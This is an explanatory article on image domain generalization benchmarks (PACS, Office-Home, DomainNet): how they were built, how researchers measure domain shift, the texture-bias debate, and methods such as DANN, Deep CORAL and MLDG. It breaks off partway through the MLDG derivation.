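# Artistic-style datasets for domain generalization: PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet

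## What is domain generalization, and how is it tested?

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. Researchers measure progress on this problem with PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, three collections of labelled images. Each collection shows the same kinds of object in several visual styles, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons, clipart and sketches. Researchers train an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, on some of the styles and test it on a style they left out. For example, a classifier that learned to recognise dogs from photographs, paintings and cartoons then has to recognise them in sketches.

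Ordinary machine learning relies on the assumption that a model will be used on the same sort of data it was trained on. Researchers study domain generalization because that assumption often fails. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) cites self-driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that are trained on one hospital's data and then do badly at other hospitals. It is harder to say whether handling sketches well is related to handling a new hospital's data well, and much of the interest of these datasets depends on the answer.

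### Domains, and what data a method may use

A domain is a set of data collected or produced under one condition. In PACS the condition is a rendering style. In other datasets it may be a camera, a hospital, or the angle by which handwritten digits are rotated. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(X, Y)$ over inputs $X$ (here, images) and labels $Y$. The distribution determines how often each image appears and which label goes with it. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the data the model is used on. Researchers train a model on the source domains and test it on the target domain, which is held out of training.

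Muandet and colleagues illustrate the problem with blood cells. A machine measures the attributes of each cell in a patient's sample, and an expert then labels the cells by type. Labeling takes a long time, so the hospital wants a classifier that works on new patients. Each patient is a separate domain. The mix of cells can differ greatly between patients, while the link between a cell's chemical attributes and its type stays largely the same.

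One approach is domain adaptation, in which the researcher may use unlabelled data from the target domain during training. With a batch of unlabelled cells from the new patient, the researcher can see how they differ from the earlier patients' cells and correct for the difference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a common method, which adds a penalty during training whenever the mean and variance of the network's internal features differ between source and target. The drawback is that someone has to repeat the procedure for every new patient.

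Domain generalization rules this out because the researcher has no data from the target domain, labelled or unlabelled. The researcher has only labelled data from several source domains, and usually knows which example came from which. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) points out that without target data, the researcher cannot infer what the shift is. The penalty on means and variances can still be used, but only to bring the source domains closer to one another, in the hope that the next domain will also be close to them.

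### The formal problem, and why it needs an assumption

Suppose there are $n$ source domains. For each $d$ from 1 to $n$ the researcher has a training set of pairs $(x_i^d, y_i^d)$, independent draws from a distribution $P(X^d, Y^d)$. The task is to find a predictor $f$ with a low expected loss on a further domain, number $n+1$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P(X^{n+1},\,Y^{n+1})}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

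Here $\ell$ is a loss function, whose value grows with the prediction error. No data from domain $n+1$ is available before the test.

Stated this broadly, the problem has no solution. For any predictor, we can construct a target domain in which every image has a different label from the one predicted, and no amount of source data could have ruled out that domain. This example is contrived, but milder ones are easy to find. Mucsányi and colleagues use a toy training set in which each shape has its own colour. A classifier that relies on colour and one that relies on shape both score 100% on it. They disagree when a shape appears in another shape's colour, and we cannot tell from the training set which is right.

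Every domain generalization method has to assume that something stays constant across domains. Muandet and colleagues assume that $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a label given an input, is stable or changes only smoothly while the inputs vary. This seems reasonable for pictures of animals, since a giraffe is a giraffe in any medium, but it doesn't ensure that a classifier will work on a new domain. A trained classifier only approximates the true relation between image and label, and an approximation fitted to one range of images can fail on another.

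*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) cites a 2010 result about domain adaptation, which is easier than domain generalization. The result shows that having only the inputs shift and a classifier that is close to ideal in both domains does not guarantee success. Many linear classification problems also require support overlap, which means that the values taken by the label-determining features in the target domain must also occur in the source domains. For PACS, this would mean that the sketches resemble the photos, paintings and cartoons in every feature that determines the label, which nobody can check without looking at the sketches.

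Another approach assumes less about each domain and more about where the domains come from. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume only that a single rule does tolerably well in every domain (with an error below 30%, say) and that the source domains are random draws from a larger family. The number of domains a learner must see before it does well on nearly all the rest depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, which is at most of order $v \log(1/\alpha)$. Here $v$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is, and $\alpha$ is the slack between the best achievable error and the error the learner has to reach. When all the domains are similar enough, the domain shattering dimension falls to 1. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) also finds that restricting the domains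 matters. The usual way to obtain a guarantee fails for arbitrary domains, but it works if the inputs of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in every domain, with the same covariance up to a scale factor.

The guarantees in these theorems depend on the number of domains, which adding more photographs does not increase. A test on PACS has three source domains, which the dataset's creators chose by hand because they differ greatly from one another. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee requires randomly sampled domains, so it does not apply. Mucsányi and colleagues say that domain generalization works in practice but that no rigorous theory explains why. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that each method makes its own assumption about what stays constant across domains, and that no one can test that assumption in advance.

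### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

The plainest method is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks the predictor with the lowest average loss over all $N$ source examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\sum_{i}\ell\big(f(x_i^d),\, y_i^d\big)$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. The researcher pools the photos, paintings and cartoons, discards the domain labels that record which images are which, and trains one classifier on all of them. Specialised methods keep the domain labels and try to use them, so ERM is the natural baseline for those methods.

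PACS has only 9,991 images, so researchers usually start from a backbone, a network already trained on a much larger dataset. That dataset is usually ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. The backbone can already turn pixels into useful features, and researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the benchmark. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tune ResNet-50, a widely used image network. They replace the final layer, which outputs ImageNet's categories, with a new one for the benchmark's classes, and continue training the whole network on the source images. They also crop, flip and recolour those images at random to make the training data more varied.

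An older option, which takes less compute, is to leave the backbone unchanged. The researcher runs each image through it once, stores the resulting numbers as fixed features, and trains only a small classifier on them. Much of the work before PACS used this approach.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

PACS has seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) and four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch). In the standard test, called leave-one-domain-out, the researcher fine-tunes a backbone on three domains and measures its accuracy on the fourth. For example, the researcher trains on photos, paintings and cartoons, then tests on sketches. This is repeated until each domain has been held out once, starting from the original backbone each time. The main score is the unweighted average of the four accuracies.

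With ERM and ResNet-50, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 79.3% on sketches, 80.8% on cartoons, 84.7% on paintings and 97.2% on photos, which averages to 85.5%. This average measures the training recipe, since each of the four scores came from a separate network. It also hides a wide spread between domains. Photos are the easiest domain and raise the average, because the backbone starts with features already tuned to photographs. Dwork and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an average error of 25% could mean perfect accuracy on three quarters of the domains and total failure on the rest.

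The protocol also relies on researchers to keep the test style out of model selection, which means choosing the learning rate, when to stop training and any settings specific to the method. These choices may draw only on source images, typically a portion kept out of training. If sketches are the test style, a researcher who tries several settings and keeps the one that does best on sketches has used test data to choose the model. Mucsányi and colleagues identify a case on PACS involving Representation Self-Challenging, a published method whose developers compared variants of one component by their accuracy on the held-out styles and kept the best one.

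### The photo-only benchmarks

The first datasets for this kind of work contained only photographs. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) released Office in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*. It has 4,652 images in 31 categories of office object, such as staplers, mugs and ring binders. Its three domains are product pictures from Amazon, digital SLR pictures and webcam pictures. The Amazon pictures have studio lighting and a standard viewpoint, while the SLR pictures show objects in real surroundings under natural light. This was a hard test for the image features of the time. In one example, a standard classifier scored 54% on new images from its own domain and 20% on images from another. Office-Caltech later added a fourth domain from Caltech-256, another photo collection, and kept the ten categories that all four shared, for a total of 2,533 images.

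The VLCS benchmark treats four existing image datasets as separate domains: PASCAL VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09. It builds on *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), in which Torralba and Efros compared popular recognition datasets, partly by testing how well a model trained on one performs on another. They wrote that some datasets meant to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves". VLCS has 10,729 images from the five classes its source datasets share (bird, car, chair, dog and person). Caltech-101 images mostly show single objects, while those from the other three datasets show whole scenes.

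The collections differ enough that a classifier trained on one can do much worse on another. In *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*, Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015) trained a separate linear classifier on each collection, using fixed features from a pretrained network. The Caltech-101 classifier scored 96.0% on Caltech-101 and 32.4% on LabelMe. Their own method trains a network to take an image from one domain and reconstruct images of the same class from all the source domains, so that its features reflect what the domains share. It averaged 68.6% on the VLCS leave-one-domain-out test, the best result at the time.

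Two years later, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) beat that result without a specialised method in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. They took AlexNet, an early deep network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on the pooled source images. It averaged 72.0% and beat every earlier specialised method on each of the four held-out collections.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the earlier methods worked on fixed features, whereas Li and colleagues adjusted the entire network. But even with fixed features, most of the specialised methods had little or no advantage over a simple baseline. A small neural network with one hidden layer and no special handling of domains scored 65.5%, and four of the six earlier methods either scored lower or beat it by less than half a point. Li and colleagues' own specialised method scored 72.1%, only a tenth of a point more than plain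 fine-tuning. They attributed the thin margin to the small gap between the VLCS domains.

The test may be easier than an accuracy of 72% suggests, because much of the remaining error seems to come from difficult pictures. When Ghifary and colleagues trained and tested their linear classifier on VOC2007 alone, it reached 66.3%. The pooled AlexNet reached 68.4% on VOC2007 without training on that collection. On each of the other three collections, it scored about 3 to 10 points below the linear classifier trained and tested on that same collection. The comparison is rough, because fine-tuning a whole network is a stronger method than fitting a linear classifier, but it suggests that a domain generalization method has less room for improvement than the 72% figure implies.

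Li and colleagues also thought the photo benchmarks were poorly motivated, because anyone who needs more photographs can collect them, but some kinds of art are harder to find. They built PACS to provide domains that differed more from each other and for which data were scarce.

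## How were the three datasets made, and how different are their domains?

Only PACS began as a domain generalization benchmark. Office-Home and DomainNet were made to test domain adaptation, and domain generalization researchers later adopted them, keeping the target images out of training.

| | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for | domain generalization | domain adaptation | domain adaptation with several source domains |
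| Images | 9,991 | about 15,500 | 586,575 (cleaned version) |
| Classes | 7 | 65 | 345 |
| Domains | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | Art, Clipart, Product, Real-World | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch |
| Images per class in each domain (average) | 357 | 60 | 283 |
| Main sources | existing photo and sketch collections, Google Images | DeviantArt, Flickr, clipart sites, Amazon | image search engines, the game Quick, Draw! |

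### PACS

Li and colleagues built PACS from three existing collections and Google Images. The photos come from Caltech-256, Google Images and Sketchy, a database that pairs photos with people's drawings of them. The sketches come from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, a collection of hand-drawn sketches. All the paintings and cartoons come from Google Images. Li and colleagues kept only the classes common to these sources, which explains why there are only seven and why they are a rather odd mix.

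The domains differ in size. *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning* (2020) lists 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, so sketches make up 39% of the dataset. In the leave-one-domain-out test, holding out the sketches leaves 6,062 images for training, while holding out the photos leaves 8,321. Sketches are the hardest test domain, and some of that difficulty may be due to having the smallest training set.

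### Office-Home

Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) released Office-Home with a new adaptation method in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They considered the existing adaptation datasets, including the photo-only Office, too small for training and testing deep networks. According to Hugging Face's *Office Home* page, a web crawler searched for around 120 kinds of object and returned more than 100,000 images. Venkateswara and colleagues then filtered them by hand for quality, size and content. The dataset has 65 classes of everyday object, such as alarm clocks and beds. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) gives its size as 15,588 images.

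Office-Home's Art and Real-World images come from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr, its Clipart images from several clipart sites, and its Product images only from Amazon. The main difficulty was finding enough public-domain images of the same object in all four domains, so some classes are small. The smallest class has 15 images in Art, 23 in Real-World, 38 in Product and 39 in Clipart. Image sizes range from 18 by 18 pixels for clipart to 6,500 by 4,900 for photographs.

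Only two of Office-Home's four domains are artistic, and one of them, Art, mixes sketches, paintings and ornaments. The other two, Product and Real-World, consist of photographs. Product images show the object without a background, as in a shop listing, while Real-World images are ordinary photos. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization*, describe the shift in Office-Home as one of style and viewpoint, with less diversity than in PACS.

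The two photographic domains are also close in practice. Venkateswara and colleagues ran eight adaptation methods on all twelve source-target pairs of domains. Every method scored highest from Real-World to Product and second highest from Product to Real-World. Their own method scored 62.5% from Real-World to Product but 31.6% from Art to Clipart. When Product is the target in a leave-one-domain-out test, the training data includes Real-World photographs of the same kinds of object. An average over the four Office-Home domains therefore only partly measures style shift.

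### DomainNet

By 2018, domain adaptation methods scored about 90% on Office, which left little room to distinguish between them. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Bai and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, a much larger test with enough domains to study adaptation from several labelled sources at once. Its 345 classes range from furniture and tools to mammals, vegetables and buildings.

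For five of the six domains, Peng and colleagues entered a class name and a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting", into several image search engines. The searches returned 1.2 million images, many of them irrelevant. The team hired 20 people to filter them, assigned two to each image, and kept an image only if both accepted it. This took about 2,500 hours, or just under four seconds per look if two people checked every image, and left 423,500 images. Later users of the dataset found that some of the remaining images had wrong labels.

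The sixth domain, quickdraw, comes from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which players draw a named object. The game stores each drawing as a series of points with their timing, so Peng and colleagues joined the points of each stroke with smooth curves to make a picture. They took 500 drawings per class, or 172,500 in all.

Classes are much less balanced in the domains that came from web searches. The dataset has 10 paintings of microwaves and 838 of nails. It classes nails as tools, but a search for "nail painting" presumably also finds many manicures. Infograph, another domain that isn't really an artistic style, consists of infographics that feature the object, so the picture may also contain text and diagrams.

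Published totals for DomainNet differ, partly because of an apparent misprint. The overview table in Peng and colleagues' paper gives 569,010 images, almost certainly with two digits swapped. The domain counts in the appendix add up to 596,010, which is consistent with the 423,500 filtered images plus the 172,500 drawings.

The other common total, 586,575, belongs to a later, cleaned version with 9,435 fewer images than the original. TensorFlow, a machine learning library, distributes this version, and the developers of the Dassl toolbox on GitHub ask users to download its file lists. The quickdraw domain is unchanged, and painting lost the most, 3,493 of its 75,759 images. The cleaned version has 48,129 clipart images, 51,605 infographics, 72,266 paintings, 172,500 quickdraw drawings, 172,947 photos and 69,128 sketches, so photos and quickdraw drawings make up well over half of it.

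### Smaller versions of DomainNet

Many experiments labelled "DomainNet" use only part of it. In *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy*, Saito and colleagues (2019) found the labels of some domains and classes very noisy, so they kept only 126 classes and four domains (real, clipart, painting and sketch). Without infograph and quickdraw, this subset looks much more like a larger PACS.

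*Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning* introduced miniDomainNet, which has the same four domains and 126 classes but shrinks the images to 96 by 96 pixels to save computing time. Training a deep network on the full dataset usually takes several days on a graphics processor. miniDomainNet has 140,006 images: 18,703 clipart images, 31,202 paintings, 65,609 photos and 24,492 sketches.

Scores on these versions can't be compared directly, even when the versions share a name. Lin and colleagues also report results on miniDomainNet, but they resized the images to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives the network over five times as many pixels. *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning* points out that the full dataset's official file lists omit t-shirts from the training images for painting but include them in the test images. The effect is probably tiny, because the original dataset has only 12 paintings of t-shirts.

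### Measuring distance from average features

Li and colleagues wanted evidence that the PACS domains differ more than those of VLCS, the older benchmark made of four photo collections. One of their measures compares the average features of each domain:

$$D_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(D_i^s \,\|\, D_j^t\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of source domains and $m$ the number of target domains, which are 3 and 1 in a leave-one-domain-out test on PACS. The weight $\lambda_i$ corrects for differences in the amount of data. $D_i^s$ and $D_j^t$ are probability distributions that stand for a source domain and a target domain. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution $p$ differs from another distribution $q$:

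$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows when $q$ gives little probability to things that are common under $p$.

Li and colleagues turned each domain's images into a probability distribution. They took fixed features from a late layer of a pretrained network, averaged them over all the images in the domain, and applied the softmax function, which converts any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one.

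The resulting divergence, averaged over the choices of held-out domain, was clearly higher for PACS than for VLCS. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the PACS images fell into separate groups by domain, while the VLCS images were mostly mixed together.

This supports the claim that PACS has the larger shift, but the measure is crude. It compares only the domains' average features, so two domains with the same average would have a divergence of zero even if one were far more varied. The average also depends on the mix of classes, so a domain with more horses than another would have different average features even if both were in the same style. The numbers also depend on the network that produced the features, so they are only useful for comparing datasets under the same network.

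### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Li and colleagues also measured the shift by how much it reduced a classifier's accuracy. They tested networks on held-out images from each domain, after training either on that domain or on the others. Training on the other domains lowered accuracy by an average of 20.2 percentage points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. They treated within-domain accuracy as an upper bound and concluded that a domain generalization method had twice as much to gain on PACS as on VLCS.

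The drop is easier to interpret than the divergence because it is measured in accuracy, which is what researchers care about. But within-domain accuracy is a good upper bound only if the domain has enough images to train on. A network trained on PACS photos alone has at most 1,670 images, while one trained on the other three styles has 8,321. A shortage of images lowers the within-domain score and makes the domains look closer than they are.

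On Office-Home, the size of the drop depends a great deal on which classifier sets the bound. Venkateswara and colleagues trained a linear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network, using only Art images, and it scored 45.0% on other Art images. In *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning*, an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, scored 58.9% on Art after training on the other three domains. The second network is stronger and the researchers fine-tuned all of it, so its higher score doesn't mean that other styles are better training data for art.

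We can calculate a similar drop for individual DomainNet domains from Peng and colleagues' results for ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet-50. They trained it on each domain separately and tested it on all the others. After training on photos, it scored 49.4% on paintings, against 66.3% after training on paintings. For clipart the scores were 48.4% and 69.3%, and for sketches 38.8% and 60.7%. These drops of 17 to 22 points are similar to the PACS average.

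The photo-trained network scored low on both infograph and quickdraw, but for different reasons. It scored 22.2% on infograph, but a network trained on infographics scored only 34.5%, so the low score is due more to the difficulty of the images than to a large domain shift. On quickdraw, it scored 6.4%, against 66.8% for a network trained on quickdraw. The drawings are quite recognisable to a network trained on them, but almost nothing learned from photos transfers.

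These results are difficult to predict from the pictures alone. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) notes that DomainNet's paintings often have as much detail as its photos, and that its sketches and quickdraw drawings are both typically grey. The resemblance between paintings and photos seems to help, as training on paintings and testing on photos gave the best result of the 30 pairings, 54.5%. But the shared greyness of sketches and quickdraw drawings helped little. ResNet-101 scored 10.9% on quickdraw after training on sketches, and 8.3% on sketches after training on quickdraw.

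Comparing accuracy drops between datasets is riskier than comparing them between domains of one dataset. When Peng and colleagues trained on five DomainNet domains together and tested on the sixth, accuracy averaged 32.9%. Networks trained on the target domain's own images averaged 58.0% with AlexNet and 63.0% with ResNet-101, a drop of 25 to 30 points. That is larger than the drop on PACS, but PACS has 7 classes and DomainNet has 345. Peng and colleagues thought the number of classes was the main source of difficulty. When they raised it from 20 to 345 on four pairs of domains, the accuracy of every method they tried fell.

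The results on miniDomainNet fit this explanation. In *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning*, ResNet-18 averaged 54.8% after training on the other domains and 69.3% after training on the target domain, a drop of 14.5 points. That is smaller than the drop on PACS, even though three of miniDomainNet's four domains have close counterparts in PACS. Leaving out quickdraw must explain part of the difference from the drop on the full DomainNet, and leaving out 219 classes probably explains some of the rest. Image size and network also differ, so we can't tell precisely how much each change contributes.

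### The A-distance and the theory behind it

Venkateswara and colleagues used a measure known as the A-distance, which depends on how easily a classifier can tell two domains apart. They mixed features of images from two domains and trained a linear classifier to say which domain each image came from. Object classes play no part in this. If $\epsilon$ is the classifier's error rate on images it did not train on, the approximate distance is

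$$2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

When the domains are indistinguishable, the classifier can only guess, so $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the distance is 0. An error rate of 5% gives a distance of 1.8, and a classifier that makes no errors gives 2.

Venkateswara and colleagues used the A-distance to evaluate their adaptation method, not to rank datasets. The distance between Office-Home domains was smaller in the features their method learned than in those of the plain pretrained network or an earlier adaptation method, as they had hoped, because the method is designed to make source and target features alike.

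The A-distance has two weaknesses as a measure of difficulty. It counts any difference that distinguishes the domains, including ones that hardly matter for recognising objects. For example, a classifier could separate Office-Home's Product images from its Real-World images just because Product images have no background. The A-distance also stops growing once the domains are perfectly separable. Photos may be as easy to tell from paintings as from sketches, yet a network trained on photos recognises objects much better in paintings than in sketches.

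The appeal of the A-distance comes from a theory of domain adaptation that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed from 2007 onwards. In its common form, the theory sets an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target domain:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of classifier $h$ in the source and target domains. The distance $d(S,T)$ depends on how much the two domains can differ as measured by the family of classifiers under study, and the A-distance is a practical approximation of it. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on the two domains. If $\lambda$ is small, bringing the domains closer lowers the upper bound on the target error. This is much of the reasoning behind methods that try to make features look the same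 in every domain.

An upper limit can be correct but too loose to be useful for prediction. $d(S,T)$ covers the worst case over a whole family of classifiers rather than the one network a researcher has trained, and $\lambda$ depends on target labels, which researchers don't have before the test. In 2021, *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* compared the theory with the behaviour of many ERM models trained on three popular domain generalization datasets. The theory did not tightly explain the models' accuracy on unseen domains.

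Three other kinds of measure predicted accuracy well. The first is related to the Fisher information, which describes how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. The second is predictive entropy, or how uncertain the predictions are. The third is maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between domains that compares the averages of their features after a nonlinear transformation. Some distances between domains can therefore help predict ERM's accuracy, but no theory yet explains why any of these three measures works.

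## How did these datasets shape the methods that researchers tried?

Because the PACS domains differ in style, many researchers treated domain generalization as the problem of separating an image's content (the object it shows) from its style (its colours, textures and type of line). For example, a classifier that recognises giraffes by their patterned coats will fail on a sketch that shows little more than an outline, but one that relies on the long neck and legs has a good chance of recognising it. Researchers therefore wanted classifiers to use an object's shape and ignore its surface appearance.

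### The texture-bias experiment

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet and ResNet, find patterns by sliding small filters across an image. Researchers commonly assumed that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this assumption in a well-known 2018 paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images whose shape and texture indicated different objects. The results suggested that standard CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

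They started with 160 photos of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They then used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture in the textures and colours of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images. One of these has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Ten people and four CNNs sorted the images into the 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fraction of a second, and their instructions did not favour shape or texture.

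The score is known as shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture's category. All other answers are left out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for the networks AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture doesn't prevent a network from using shape. Features learned from stylized images also transferred to ordinary images much better than the reverse. After training on ordinary ImageNet, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for only 16.4% of stylized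 images, compared with 82.6% of ordinary images after training on stylized ones.

This gave domain generalization researchers a plausible explanation for the low scores on sketches, which have hardly any texture, and suggested that restyling the training images might help.

### What later work found about texture bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the texture bias to the training data and how researchers process it. One cause was the random cropping in standard ImageNet training, which shows the network a random part of each image, sometimes as little as 8%, and often cuts off the object's outline. Cropping around the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. With milder random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2% without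 any stylized images.

As the network's shape bias rose to 62.2%, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet categories, rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Almost all of that gain came by the time shape bias had reached 36.1%, when accuracy on the drawings was already 29.8%.

Other researchers have questioned whether the cue-conflict images measure what they seem to. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so the texture category fills more of the image. The texture also carries colour and pieces of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The background seems to matter a good deal. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences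 in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised shape bias about as much as training on stylized images did.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up the object's parts. People kept 76% on the 6 by 6 version. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. But the result depends partly on how strong each manipulation is. By their own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, so the test may understate how much the network uses texture.

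Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. They also found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% on average. People often disagreed about what the texture was.

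More shape bias probably does not make a network more robust in general, either. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with more shape bias are usually more accurate when the style changes but less accurate on noisy images. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) finds no broad link between shape bias and generalization, although shape bias may help with images that lack ImageNet's textures. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that some reduction in texture bias helps with drawings and similar images.

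Newer models still differ from people on the original test. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measured shape bias in vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Most had a shape bias between about 53% and 74% when answering questions about the images.

### Matching feature distributions

One family of methods tries to make a network's features look the same in every domain, so that a classifier trained on those features cannot depend on style. Researchers developed these methods for domain adaptation before PACS existed.

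Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, did this with a method known as DANN. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses those numbers to name the object, and a domain classifier uses the same numbers to guess which domain the image came from. Training has two opposing aims:

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

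Here $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the weights of the feature extractor, label predictor and domain classifier. The two losses measure errors in naming the object and in guessing the domain, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts the domain classifier to reduce its errors and the feature extractor to increase them, but the extractor must also keep the information that the label predictor needs.

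This takes one extra layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. Neural networks learn by passing an image forward to get a prediction, then passing gradients backward to work out how to change each weight. The extra layer leaves the features unchanged going forward and multiplies the gradients by a negative number going backward. The same training step therefore improves the domain classifier and changes the features to make its task harder.

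Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, proposed a simpler method that needs no domain classifier. It adds a penalty for differences between the covariance matrices of two domains. A covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. For $d$ features, the penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2$$

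where $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the source and target. The double bars with the subscript $F$ and the square mean that we subtract one matrix from the other, square every entry and add up the results.

The penalty is useless by itself, because the network could make it zero by giving every image the same features. Sun and Saenko therefore trained with both the penalty and the classification loss. On the photo-only Office dataset, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. Without the penalty, the distance between the two domains grew to at least 100 times the distance with it.

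Domain generalization provides no target images, so researchers can only use these methods to match the source domains to one another. This weakens the theoretical case for them, because Ben-David's bound depends on the distance between source and target, and bringing photos closer to cartoons need not bring either closer to sketches. Matching can also do harm when one domain has many more horses than another, because making the overall features identical may force some horses' features to resemble those of another class.

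### Rehearsing the held-out test

Because the leave-one-domain-out test uses an unseen style, researchers also tried imitating it during training by holding out one of the source styles for practice tests. The team that built PACS developed this idea into MLDG (meta-learning domain generalization). *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) adapted it from MAML, a method for preparing a network to learn new tasks from a few examples. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) explains that MLDG transfers knowledge between domains instead of between tasks.

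Suppose the source domains are photos, paintings and cartoons. One training step works as follows:

1. Set one domain aside as a practice test, say cartoons.
2. Compute the loss on photos and paintings, $F(\Theta)$, where $\Theta$ stands for the network's weights.
3. Work out where an ordinary training step on photos and paintings would move the weights. The result is $\Theta' = \Theta - \alpha F'(\Theta)$, where $F'$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size.
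4. Compute the loss on cartoons with those new weights, $G(\Theta')$.
5. Go back to the original weights and change them so as to reduce both losses.

Repeated over many splits, this amounts to minimising

$$F(\Theta) + \beta\, G\big(\Theta - \alpha F'(\Theta)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the practice test. Li and colleagues show what this does by approximating the second term with a straight line, which is reasonable when $\alpha$ is small:

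$$F(\Theta) + \beta\, G(\Theta) - \beta\alpha\; F'(\Theta)\cdot G'(\Theta)$$

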